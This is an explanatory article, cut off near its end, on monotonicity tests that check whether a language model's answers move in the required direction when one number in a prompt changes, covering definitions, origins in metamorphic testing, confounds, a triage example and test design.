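# Monotonicity tests: checking that a language model's answers move the right way when a number in the prompt changes

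## What a monotonicity test is

A monotonicity test is a way to find errors in a language model's answers without knowing the right answers. The tester asks the model the same question several times, changing one number each time, and checks that the answers move in the direction they must. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) gives the example of a forecasting model that puts candidate X's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and by at least 5% at 0.50. Whenever X wins by at least 5%, X also wins by at least 1%, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. At least one of the probabilities must be wrong, and the tester can tell this before the election.

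Yuan and colleagues made those numbers up for illustration, but the fault is common enough in real models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models groups of related forecasting questions, each in a separate conversation. They checked the answers against probability rules, including the ordering of nested events. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios.

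The *prompt template* is the fixed wording of such a question, "What is the probability that X wins by at least __% of the vote?", and the *numerical parameter* is the number that fills the blank. Many templates have several blanks. A loan application might state an income, a debt and an age. One full setting of all three is a *base case*, from which the tester varies a single parameter. The resulting prompts, identical except for the value of that parameter, form a *sweep*. The *expected direction* is the way the answer should move, if it moves at all, as the parameter rises. In the election example, the probability should go down as the winning margin rises. Answers that move the other way are a *violation*. The election sweep is also a *ladder*, a sweep in which each event implies the next (a win by at least 5% implies a win by at least 4%, which implies a win by at least 3%). Its expected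 direction is a *hard constraint* because it follows from logic alone, whereas "a higher income should not shrink the loan" is a *soft expectation*, which rests on knowledge of lending and can have exceptions.

### Monotone functions and ties

We can treat the model's answer as a function f of the parameter t. The function is non-decreasing if t ≤ t′ always implies f(t) ≤ f(t′), and strictly increasing if t < t′ always implies f(t) < f(t′). Reversing the inequality between the answers gives the definitions of non-increasing and strictly decreasing. A function is monotone if it is either non-decreasing or non-increasing. The strict definitions differ only in ruling out ties, so answers of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.55 as t increases are non-decreasing but not strictly increasing.

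Most tests should use the weak form, because that is all the logic supports. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the rule from the inclusion of one event in another. If B happens whenever A does, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The gap between them is the probability that B happens without A, which can be zero but not negative. It is zero for "at least 10.2 seats" and "at least 10.8 seats", which describe the same event, so the same answer to both is correct. Rounding also produces ties. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often gave probabilities in multiples of 5%. On that scale, 0.42 and 0.41 both round to 0.40.

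Some tests don't allow ties. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, compared a model's probability for a claim with its probabilities for a narrower and a broader version, and required a strict inequality both times. Unlike the weak form, this rule catches a model that returns the same number whatever the question. But it also fails a model that correctly gives probability 0 to both an impossible claim and its narrower version. A tie is therefore poor evidence of an error. Checking whether a model ignores the parameter altogether requires a separate measurement.

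### Why the test needs no answer key

Fluri and colleagues give the general form of a consistency check. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the true answers, which exist but which the tester does not know. A consistency rule consists of two relations, P and Q, such that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. The model f is consistent with the rule if its outputs satisfy Q too:

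P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Suppose the inputs satisfy P but the outputs break Q. If every output were correct, Q would hold, so at least one output is wrong.

In a monotonicity test, P is the statement that the prompts come from one template and differ only in the parameter, with t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₙ. Q is the statement that the answers are also in order. In one of their sweeps, Fluri and colleagues asked "What will be the 100 meter men's sprint record by the year …?" for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. A record time cannot rise, so the five answers must satisfy f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) ≥ f(x₃) ≥ f(x₄) ≥ f(x₅). Anyone can check that the years go up and the times do not, without knowing the actual record in 2040.

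The argument shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. In the election example, the answers were 0.40 for the 1% margin and 0.50 for the larger one. The true probabilities might be 0.50 and 0.40, in which case both answers are wrong. They might equally be 0.40 and 0.30, in which case the answer for the 1% margin is right. Yuan and colleagues use these cases to warn against the obvious repair of moving both answers to 0.45, which helps in the first case but spoils a correct forecast in the second.

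The pair of answers is defective whatever one thinks probabilities are, even if a single election has no "true probability" for a forecast to miss. Betting shows why. Filbry and colleagues test models with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. The test assumes that a forecaster will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. An opponent sells the forecaster the ticket on the 5% margin for 0.50, buys the ticket on the 1% margin for 0.40, and is 0.10 ahead before the vote. If X wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If X wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, the opponent collects another 1. Otherwise, neither ticket pays. The forecaster loses at least 0.10 in every case.

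Monotonicity tests are most useful when the correct answers will be known only later, or never. Yuan and colleagues point out that a forecast's consistency with other forecasts can be checked immediately, before the event shows whether the forecast was accurate. Fluri and colleagues add the example of legal judgments. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it.

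### What the test is not

Several other tests also give a model variants of one prompt. In a paraphrase test, the tester changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues worded each question in four ways, asking about events such as an armed conflict between the United States and China, and measured inconsistency as the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the model gave. Any difference between answers counts against the model in a paraphrase test, whereas a monotonicity test lets them differ by any amount as long as they do not move the wrong way.

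Testers also change the numbers in arithmetic problems and mark the new answers. For example, a problem might ask how far a train travels in three hours at 60 kilometres an hour, and a second version might change the time to four hours. The right answers are 180 and 240 kilometres. A model that answers 170 and 230 gets both wrong but passes the monotonicity test, because it gave the larger number for the longer journey. Marking the answers is the more demanding test, so testers who can work out the right answers have little reason to check only the order.

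Repeating an identical prompt measures how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Fluri and colleagues did this as a control for their paraphrase test. When they gave GPT-3.5-turbo an identical question four times, the answers were more than 0.2 apart in 6% of cases, compared with around 30% for four different wordings. A monotonicity test needs a similar control, because random variation alone can put two answers in the wrong order.

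The word "monotonicity" has two other uses unrelated to these tests. In logic, it describes quantifiers such as "some" (if some dogs bark, then some animals bark). In preference training, it refers to whether teaching a model that people prefer one response to another raises the preferred response's score, a question that Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) study in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*.

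### Where the method came from

The idea predates language models and comes from software engineering. Testers usually assume that they have an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered programs that have no practical oracle. Their best example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a large network. Checking that the path exists is easy, but checking that no shorter one exists can be as hard as the original problem. So they use metamorphic testing, which runs the program again on related inputs and checks that the outputs are consistent. In a network without one-way links, the distance from y to x must equal the distance from x to y. For any point on the shortest path, the distance from x to that point plus the distance from that point to y must also equal the distance from x to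 y. If either check fails, the program has a bug.

Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that a tester has to state the relation between inputs and outputs only once, and can then use it to judge any number of automatically generated tests without labelled answers.

Chen and colleagues' network relations are equalities, but the same scheme also works with inequalities. For example, loosening the conditions of a database query should never reduce the number of results. In 2020, two groups brought inequality relations to machine learning.

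Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, tested classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories, here with the categories in a fixed order. In their running example a decision tree grants loans on the scale no, low, medium, high. It offers a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars, no children and a contract duration of 9. Raise the duration to 10, leave the rest alone, and the offer drops to medium. What makes the example instructive is that the tree classifies all of its training cases correctly, and that in those cases a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. A model can fit orderly data perfectly and still be disorderly in between. To find such pairs in a model whose workings they could not see, Sharma and Wehrheim trained a decision tree to imitate it, had a logic solver compute violations in the tree,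 and then tried these out on the real model. (They call a model "weakly" monotone if the rule holds when all other inputs stay fixed, and "strongly" monotone if it holds even when the others change. Both of their definitions allow ties. A sweep tests the version with the other inputs fixed.)

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems. It distinguishes invariance tests, where the output should not change, from directional expectation tests, where it should change in a known way. One directional test added a sentence such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines. The sentiment score was not supposed to become more positive, and a rise of more than 0.1 counted as a failure. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6% of these cases and Microsoft's failed 0.8%. CheckList also popularised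 templates with slots, which the software fills from word lists in every combination. A monotonicity test uses the same kind of template for its prompts, with a number in the slot.

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gave such tests a common formal language. A k-safety property is a requirement that takes k runs of the model to check. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" takes one run. The rule that an applicant who is refused a loan should also be refused with a lower income takes two, and a sweep over five dates takes five. One of the paper's specifications concerns COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. The test program picks a person, adds between 1 and 10 felonies to the record, discards the case if the total exceeds 20, and requires that the predicted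 risk not go down. The conditions on inputs and outputs correspond to P and Q. Christakis and colleagues wrote 12 properties for this dataset, and a neural network violated 7 of them.

Fluri and colleagues, who describe their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing, then applied monotonicity checks to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They found violations in forecasts and in bail decisions, where the prompts were rewritten COMPAS records.

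Metamorphic testing of language models remains little studied, according to Terragni. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations drawn from earlier work on language processing, and found an average failure rate of 18%. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, only around 62% were genuine. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and the software had scored some pairs of outputs as different when both were acceptable. A numerical sweep avoids much of this trouble because the wording stays the same and comparing 0.50 with 0.40 takes no judgment about meaning. It doesn't guard against the tester getting the expected direction wrong.

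## When a direction can be required

If the tester gets the expected direction wrong, correct answers will count as violations. The chance of this mistake depends on why the tester expects that direction.

### From logic to data

The strongest reason to require a direction is that one event includes another, as with the winning margins in the election example. Deadlines work the same way, since anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2035. The same holds without numbers. As Fluri and colleagues note, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. This assumes that the two questions share everything else, such as the start date and the source that will settle the answer. Small changes of wording can also matter. If "before" is changed to "in", the 2035 event no longer includes the 2030 one,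 because a party that governs in 2030 may be out of office in 2035.

A cumulative count cannot fall over time if it runs from a fixed start and nothing ever leaves it. For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by year X cannot fall as X rises, because nobody can undo a climb. One of Fluri and colleagues' questions asks how many new medicines the US drug regulator, the FDA, will approve "by the year X". Someone who takes this to mean approvals in that year alone could correctly give a lower number for a later year.

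Whether a direction can be required also depends on the kind of estimate. Fluri and colleagues asked for a single best number, which could mean the average, the median or the most likely value. If a count can only grow, its average and median cannot fall, but its most likely value can. Suppose that by 2030 one, two or three people will have finished some rare climb, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The most likely number is three. If only one person has finished by then, exactly one more will follow by 2035; otherwise, nobody will. By 2035 the number is two with probability 60% and three with probability 40%, so the most likely number has dropped to two. Real forecasts will rarely behave like this, but asking for the median rules out the problem and has no drawback.

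One option dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Suppose a model prefers a 10% chance of 100 dollars to 5 dollars in cash. If the prize rises to 200 dollars at the same odds, the new gamble dominates the old one, so the model should still choose it over the cash. This assumes that nothing else about the offer has changed. It also assumes that more money is better, which is a value judgment and does not follow from logic alone.

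Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, apply the idea to preferences in general. Except in unusual cases, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer a version of A with more of what makes A desirable to B. They used series of seven statements, graded from least to most desirable. To check that the models accepted these rankings, the researchers had the models choose between statements from the same series, and on average they chose the intended one 97% of the time. But when the researchers compared each statement with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the series, only about 60% of the resulting sequences of choice rates were free of reversals, counting any dip as the statements became more desirable. Disagreement with the rankings therefore cannot explain most of the reversals.

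Domain knowledge gives weaker support. An adult who takes 28 breaths a minute is more worrying than one who takes 16, provided that both are at rest and neither has just run for a bus. Fluri and colleagues ran into the limits of such knowledge in their bail experiment. Earlier researchers had asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because beyond some number of past crimes one more might conceivably lower the true chance of reoffending, however unlikely that is. Granting bail only because the record is longer would be unfair whatever the statistics turned out to be. The change of question replaced an uncertain claim about offenders with a norm that hardly anyone disputes. (They tried the reoffending question as well, and the inconsistencies looked similar.)

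The weakest reason to require a direction is a regularity found in data, such as people buying less of a product when its price goes up. It describes an average over many buyers and products and may not hold at every step. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model played shoppers choosing between Pampers and Huggies, 1,000 times at each Pampers price. Pampers' share fell overall as its price rose, but with small increases at 35 and 40 cents. A tester who requires a fall at every step will report both increases as violations. The regularity better supports a looser requirement, such as a lower share at the highest price than at the lowest.

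### Soundness and completeness

Fluri and colleagues describe the choice between strict and loose expectations in terms of soundness and completeness. A test is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and it is more complete if it finds more of the existing errors. Strict expectations favour soundness, while loose ones turn up more possible errors, which a person then has to vet.

Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in income. In 20 of the pairs, a sensible lender would offer the higher earner less, because the higher income disqualifies them from a subsidised scheme. A flawless model would therefore produce 20 violations. If a real model produces 50, at least 30 of them are errors, but the tester cannot tell which from the count alone. False alarms can make up a large share of the violations, as Terragni's hand check showed.

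No hard constraint governs the size of a loan or the urgency of a medical case, so a tester who accepts only hard constraints will leave some of the most consequential uses of language models untested. It makes more sense to test soft expectations too and report those results separately, so that readers who doubt the soft expectations can still rely on the results for the hard constraints.

### Where plausible directions fail

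Fluri and colleagues treat it as a hard constraint that sports records never get worse, but a governing body can annul a record. In 1989, after Ben Johnson had admitted doping, athletics officials annulled the 9.83 seconds he had run over 100 metres in 1987, and the official record went back up to Carl Lewis's 9.92. This hardly matters for the paper's results, since annulments are rare and a forecaster who expected one would still have to explain why it should fall between 2032 and 2036. A tester can remove the exception for annulled records by asking for the fastest time that anyone will have run by the end of year X, excluding any run that officials annul at any date. A later year can only add eligible runs, so the fastest time cannot get slower.

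For many medical measurements, both very low and very high readings are dangerous. In *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the Royal College of Physicians gives each vital sign up to 3 points, with more points for more worrying readings. A temperature of 35.0 °C or less scores 3, one between 36.1 and 38.0 scores 0, and one of 39.1 or more scores 2. Systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two numbers) scores 3 at 90 or below and also at 220 or above. Breathing rate and pulse also score points for both low and high readings.

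Oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen, is the only measurement on the chart whose score moves in one direction over its whole range, and this is true only on the standard scale. A second scale is used for patients whose lung disease calls for a lower target. If such a patient is receiving extra oxygen, a saturation of 90% scores 0 and 97% scores 3. A tester who required that higher saturation never be rated more urgent, without excluding these patients, would mark a well-informed answer as a violation.

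Doubling every payoff in a game doesn't determine which way a model's answer should move. In standard theory, a player picks the option with the highest expected utility, and doubling every utility leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 instead of 3, and one who betrays a betrayer gets 1 instead of 0. After doubling, the comparisons are 10 against 6 and 2 against 0, so betrayal is still better in both cases and the theory requires the same choice. If the payoffs are sums of money, a cautious player may choose differently at higher stakes, but the direction of the change depends on how that player's caution varies with the amounts. Payoff-scaling experiments can therefore show whether a model reacts to the stakes, but not that it moved the wrong way.

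Moral questions have similar turning points. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) requires a direction only when one quantity changes along a single scale and every other morally relevant feature stays the same. Even so, in one of its scenarios, recommending an upgrade to a customer is plausibly helpful at a low price and harmful at a high one.

### When the number carries other information

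Requiring a direction assumes that changing the number changes nothing else, but a number can be a clue to things the prompt leaves out. For example, a higher price may suggest better quality or a more expensive shop. If a model then predicts more sales at the higher price, its answer may be sensible for a different situation from the one the tester had in mind.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, give the most thorough evidence for this. They picked 40 grocery and household products, from Coca-Cola to cat food, and tested each at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They told GPT-4o mini that it was a customer in a grocery store, gave it a product's current price and asked whether it would buy the product. Each prompt mentioned only one price, and they collected 50 answers for every product at every price. For comparison, they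 asked about 1,000 Americans the same kind of question about all 40 products, each at a random price.

The people bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more as the price first rose, then less as it rose further, so their average demand curve was an upside-down U. The curve kept that shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, an unusual price for a shop.

To find out why, they had the model fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's previous purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These things may well go together in real shops, but the experiment should hold them constant to measure the effect of price alone.

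Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at 8 dollars" can mean that someone set the price to 8 dollars, or that it happens to be 8 dollars. Let D be the price, Y the sales and U everything else that affects sales, with Y = βD + U. If an experimenter sets the price at random, U is unrelated to D, and the slope of sales against price is β. If the price just happens to be what it is, the slope is

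β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D).

Suppose that raising the price by a dollar, with nothing else changed, cuts sales by 2 units, but that shops charging a dollar more also tend to be better in ways that add 3 units. Someone comparing shops will then see sales rise by 1 unit per dollar. That is the correct slope for predicting a shop's sales from its price, but the correct slope for predicting the effect of a price change is a fall of 2 units per dollar. Since the prompt is the same for both questions, a model that answers one correctly must get the other wrong, however capable it is.

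Surveys of people have the same problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) found that calling a country "a democracy" changes what respondents believe about where it is. Filling in background details helps with beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but the paper found that other beliefs still differ between respondents who read different descriptions.

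How much this threatens monotonicity testing depends on what the number does in the prompt. A price, an income or a blood pressure describes the case, so changing it can change what the reader infers about the rest of the case. A threshold or a deadline only determines which question the tester asks about the same future. For example, the 1% and 5% questions are about the same election, whatever the model assumes about the candidates.

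Thresholds can still act as hints. A question about inflation above 20% may suggest that inflation is already high, and a model that sees each question in a separate conversation may raise its estimate in response. If it then gives a higher probability to exceeding a higher threshold than to exceeding a lower one, the hint may explain why, but the two probabilities are still open to a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss). Joint elicitation removes the difference in hints by showing the model every threshold at once.

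Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the number was chosen. The revised prompt tells the model that it is an expert predicting how a customer will answer a survey, that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price. For every GPT model they tried, the revision narrowed the average gap between the model's purchase rates and those of the human sample, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the gap fell from 0.532 to 0.397. After they had trained the model on survey answers about other products, the revision reduced the gap from 0.134 to 0.113.

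The remedy is easy to apply and probably worth using, but these results don't show how well it would work in a monotonicity test. A gap of 0.397 is very large on a scale that ends at 1. A curve can also move closer to the human one and still slope upwards in places, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. The revised prompt also did more than describe the random prices. It changed the model's role from a customer to an expert on customers, which might have helped by itself.

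Nobody who uses a model to assess real loan applications will tell it that a computer drew the income at random, so a model whose answers move the right way only after that explanation may still fail in use. The explanation is more useful for diagnosing violations. If a violation disappears once the model is told how the number was chosen, the number was probably carrying other information. If the violation persists, other information is a much less plausible cause.

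### Repairing a doubtful test

The simplest repair is to state what stays fixed. If the prompt describes a product's quality, a model has less reason to infer quality from price. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. They described the quality of both, left out brand names, and raised the premium price in steps to twice its starting value without changing the descriptions. All ten models in this analysis chose the premium version less often as its price rose. Doubling its price relative to the standard one cut its share by 15 percentage points on average. These models were mostly newer than the ones Gui and Toubia tested, and the task was different, so the fixed descriptions may not be the only reason for the result.

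Gui and Toubia show that stating more facts can make simulated customers less realistic. When they fixed the price of a rival product at $8.26, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost that much or less and never if it cost more, whereas real shoppers are less attentive. Adding facts about the customers also helped only up to a point. The gap from human answers was 0.225 with 14 demographic facts, fell to 0.097 with the addition of a score for how readily a person spends money, and rose back to 0.193 with 30 facts. This is a serious problem for imitating shoppers but a smaller one for a monotonicity test, because a customer who buys at any price up to $8.26 and never above it still responds monotonically to price.

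Where the direction holds only over part of the scale, the tester can restrict the range. For example, blood pressures from 80 to 120 give a clear direction and leave out the high pressures that are also dangerous. If both ends matter, it is better to split the sweep at the turning point and run two tests with opposite directions, though this requires knowing roughly where the turning point is. Libert and colleagues use a test that doesn't require knowing the direction. They accept steady movement either way and penalise only turning back, so a model that moves steadily in the wrong direction passes.

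Some tests can be rewritten so that the direction follows from a definition, as with the annulled records. A rewrite goes too far if it guarantees a pass whatever the model answers. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model state how much customers would pay, and count a sale whenever that amount is at least the price. This is a good way to get a usable demand curve, but it can't test the model for monotonicity, because sales cannot rise with the price under this counting rule.

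When no repair works, the tester should drop the test. Ajayi and colleagues started with 30 categories of outcomes and immediately discarded eight that had no clear direction, including books and films, where spending more time does not keep getting better. Further exclusions and screening left 146 series of statements. They then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each step was a real improvement and put the shuffled statements in order, and 100 series passed. A model acting as judge may make the same mistakes as the models under test, so a human expert is safer for medical or legal questions. Dropping doubtful series also makes a test less complete, since models may err most often where the ranking is hard to see.

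### A worked specification

A triage question illustrates these choices. The template describes an adult in an emergency department who is alert, at rest, not pregnant and breathing ordinary air, with a pulse of 80 and no long-term lung disease. It then gives four more numbers, and the model must rate from 0 to 100 how urgently the patient needs assessment by a clinician trained in acute illness. In the base case the breathing rate is 16, the oxygen saturation 98%, the systolic pressure 120 and the temperature 37.0 °C. Each sweep changes one of these four numbers.

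| Parameter | Range and test values | Expected direction | Ground: points in the NEWS chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–30: 16, 22, 28 | Urgency must not fall as the rate rises | 0 at 12–20, 2 at 21–24, 3 from 25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 88–100: 90, 93, 95, 98 | Urgency must not rise as saturation rises | 3 up to 91, 2 at 92–93, 1 at 94–95, 0 from 96 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 80–120: 85, 95, 105, 120 | Urgency must not rise as pressure rises | 3 up to 90, 2 at 91–100, 1 at 101–110, 0 at 111–219 |
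| Temperature (°C), upper sweep | 37–41: 37.0, 38.5, 39.5 | Urgency must not fall as temperature rises | 0 at 36.1–38.0, 1 at 38.1–39.0, 2 from 39.1 |
| Temperature (°C), lower sweep | 34–37: 34.5, 35.5, 37.0 | Urgency must not rise as temperature rises | 3 up to 35.0, 1 at 35.1–36.0, 0 at 36.1–38.0 |

Each sweep has one test value per band because the chart gives every reading within a band the same score. For example, 13 and 19 breaths a minute score the same, so the chart gives no reason to call 19 more urgent. The ranges leave out extreme readings because, again, the number can carry other information. An oxygen saturation of 50% in an alert patient suggests a faulty sensor more than a dying patient.

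The facts held fixed matter just as much. Ruling out lung disease keeps the patient on the standard oxygen scale. Saturation stays at 98% while the breathing rate varies because, at a low saturation, a falling rate can be a bad sign. A patient in a severe asthma attack, for example, may breathe more slowly out of exhaustion.

In *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), the Royal College of Physicians calls for an urgent response from ward staff when any single measurement scores 3. Four of the five sweeps reach that score, so a sensible model should give clearly different answers at the two ends of each. The upper temperature sweep reaches only 2 points, so nearly equal answers there would not be surprising. All five directions are soft expectations, so a clinician should review each violation before anyone counts it as an error.

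## Building the test and running it over many variables

A specification like the triage one defines what to vary and which way the answers should move. The tester still has to write the prompts, send them and collect the answers. Careless choices in these steps can create violations that have little to do with the model's judgment, or hide violations that matter.

### From template to stored answers

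The template should fix the terms of the question as well as the facts of the case. Yuan and colleagues gave their forecaster the forecast date, the date the question would be settled, the question, and the rules for settling it. If a template leaves out the forecast date, the model has to infer it, and may infer a different date from one prompt to the next.

Many templates also contain a worked example to show the model how to answer, and the example can bias the result. For their monotonicity questions, Fluri and colleagues used an example about how many people will have climbed all fourteen 8,000-metre peaks by 2030. It started from 44 climbers, added 2.5 a year for nine years and rounded the total to 67. A model that copies this method will never give a lower count for a later year, as long as it uses the same starting number and rate. The example may therefore have made the models look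 more consistent on counts. It probably helped less with sprint records, which fall over time and at an uneven rate.

The next step is to choose the values. Close spacing makes a test demanding, but rounding can then hide or exaggerate small changes. Suppose a forecaster's probability should fall by one percentage point from each threshold to the next, and the model answers in multiples of 5%. Most neighbouring answers will tie, and near a rounding boundary an error of one point can show up as a violation of five. Wide spacing avoids this but can miss a dip between two values. A sensible sweep includes both ends of the range, a few values between them and at least one pair of close neighbours. All the values should have the same format, since a change from "950,000" to "1 million" alters the wording as well as the number.

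Base cases can come from random combinations of values or from real records. Random combinations cover unusual cases but also produce people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with twenty previous convictions. Real records are more believable, but they cluster around common cases, so they include few rare combinations. For their bail experiment, Fluri and colleagues started from 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered versions of each, either by switching the arrest charge between a misdemeanour and a felony or by changing the number of earlier crimes, for a total of 17,160 records including the originals. It is worth using both kinds of base case and reporting their results separately.

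The reply needs a fixed format so software can find the number. Fluri and colleagues asked for the number on the last line, after a set label, and discarded replies without a valid number there. Discards can bias a test if the model refuses or rambles more often at extreme values, because the answers should differ most there. The tester should count the discards at each value.

The tester must also choose between separate elicitation, with each prompt in its own conversation, and joint elicitation, with the whole sweep in one conversation. Joint elicitation is an easier test because a model that sees the whole sweep can put its answers in order. Separate elicitation better matches a system that will assess loan applicants one at a time. With separate elicitation, though, a model that can search the web, as the forecaster of Yuan and colleagues could, may find different news articles for two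 thresholds of the same ladder, and its answers then differ for reasons other than the threshold.

A model's answers vary by chance, so the tester should also send each prompt several times. Fluri and colleagues sent each prompt three or six times, depending on the model's randomness setting, and took the median answer. The tester should send the prompts in shuffled order. If they run from low values to high ones and the provider updates the model halfway through, the update will look like an effect of the parameter.

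Finally, the tester should keep every full reply, along with the model version and settings. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for the probability of an event and of its opposite, some of the answers were hugely inconsistent. The replies showed that the model had often misread the word "not", or had understood the question but then put the probability of the opposite event on the last line. From the numbers alone, these errors would have looked like severely contradictory forecasts.

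### How the answer scale changes the answers

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five language models score the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model scored the texts on 16 scales. The scales allowed either decimals or only whole numbers, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and either included negative numbers or did not. To compare them, the researchers converted a score r on a scale from a to b into

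z = (r − a) / (b − a),

which always lies between 0 and 1. They then compared the 40 pairs of scales that differ in a single feature.

Changing one feature moved the converted score by about 0.10 on average, and about 20% of texts ended up in a different third of the scale. Toxicity ratings were affected most. Depending on the feature, 29% to 40% of comments changed category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Jo and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity has no opposite. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to use 0, the midpoint, for "not toxic", and they put many more comments in the top third than they did on scales without negative numbers. Adding detailed scoring guidelines made almost no difference.

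Rounding explains part of the movement. On a three-point scale of whole numbers, the only possible converted scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so rounding alone would shift evenly spread scores by 0.125 on average. Switching from decimals to whole numbers on three-point scales moved scores by 0.146, not much more than that. On 21-point scales, rounding should account for only about 0.0125, yet the scores moved by 0.078. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the models sampled their answers at random, but the scale itself also seems to affect the scores.

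This is less of a problem for a monotonicity test, because the answers keep their order if a scale pushes every answer in a sweep upwards. Jo and colleagues did not measure whether the order changed. Their results are a good reason not to compare violation rates from tests that used different scales.

Coarse scales can hide violations or exaggerate them. Suppose the answers should rise over a sweep, and the model uses a five-point scale whose scores convert to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If it would have answered 0.60 and then 0.52 on a finer scale, it now answers 0.5 both times, and the violation disappears. If it would have answered 0.63 and then 0.62, it now answers 0.75 and then 0.5, so a trivial violation becomes a large one. A scale from 0 to 100 avoids most of this if the model uses more than the round numbers. It also suits urgency, which has no opposite either. Jo and colleagues recommend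 checking the main findings on at least one other scale, which the tester can do on a sample of the base cases to save prompts.

### Letting a model write the questions

Software can fill in the values for a template with a number in it. Ladders about many different events take more work, because somebody has to write each question and check that every event implies the next. Fluri and colleagues wrote some of their 50 monotonicity questions by hand, had GPT-4 generate similar ones, and filtered the results themselves. They warn that GPT-4 may do better on questions it wrote, so its measured error rate may be too low. Its passes on those questions are therefore slightly weaker evidence of consistency, but its violations still count fully as evidence of inconsistency.

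Yuan and colleagues automated more of the process. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a ladder around each one. A language model judge then approved 1,562 of the 1,587 ladders. The researchers read 50 of the approved ladders, chosen at random, and found no mistakes.

A clean sample of 50 leaves room for some mistakes among the other ladders, and a short calculation shows how much. Let p be the share of approved ladders that are faulty. A randomly chosen ladder is sound with probability 1 − p, and 50 of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. If p were 2%, this would happen 36% of the time, so a clean audit would be nothing special. If p were 10%, it would happen only about 0.5% of the time. By convention, researchers rule out any p that would make the clean audit less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

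(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.0582.

The upper bound is therefore 5.82%, at 95% confidence. Among 1,562 ladders, that allows for about 90 faulty ones.

Yuan and colleagues also audited the other two kinds of group they generated, checking 50 negations and 50 sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. They again found no mistakes. Pooling all 150 checks lowers the bound on the error rate to 1.98%, but that figure applies to an equal mix of the three kinds. For ladders alone, the bound is still 5.82%, and getting it under 1% would take 299 checks without a mistake.

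Whether 5.82% is good enough depends on how often the model under test fails. If 40% of the ladders show violations, faulty ladders can explain only a small part of them, but if only 4% do, faulty ladders could explain them all. A reader's time is then best spent checking the roughly 60 ladders that produced violations.

### Three designs and their costs

A tester can try every value of a single parameter, but testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each takes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 prompts. At one prompt per second, that would take 113 days, and running each prompt three times would take most of a year.

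The usual economy is to sweep one parameter at a time. The tester picks 200 base cases at random from the grid of possible settings, then moves each parameter in turn through its four other values while the rest stay put. Each base case takes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 prompts, so the total is 8,200. In general, B base cases with d parameters at n values each take

B × (1 + d × (n − 1)) prompts.

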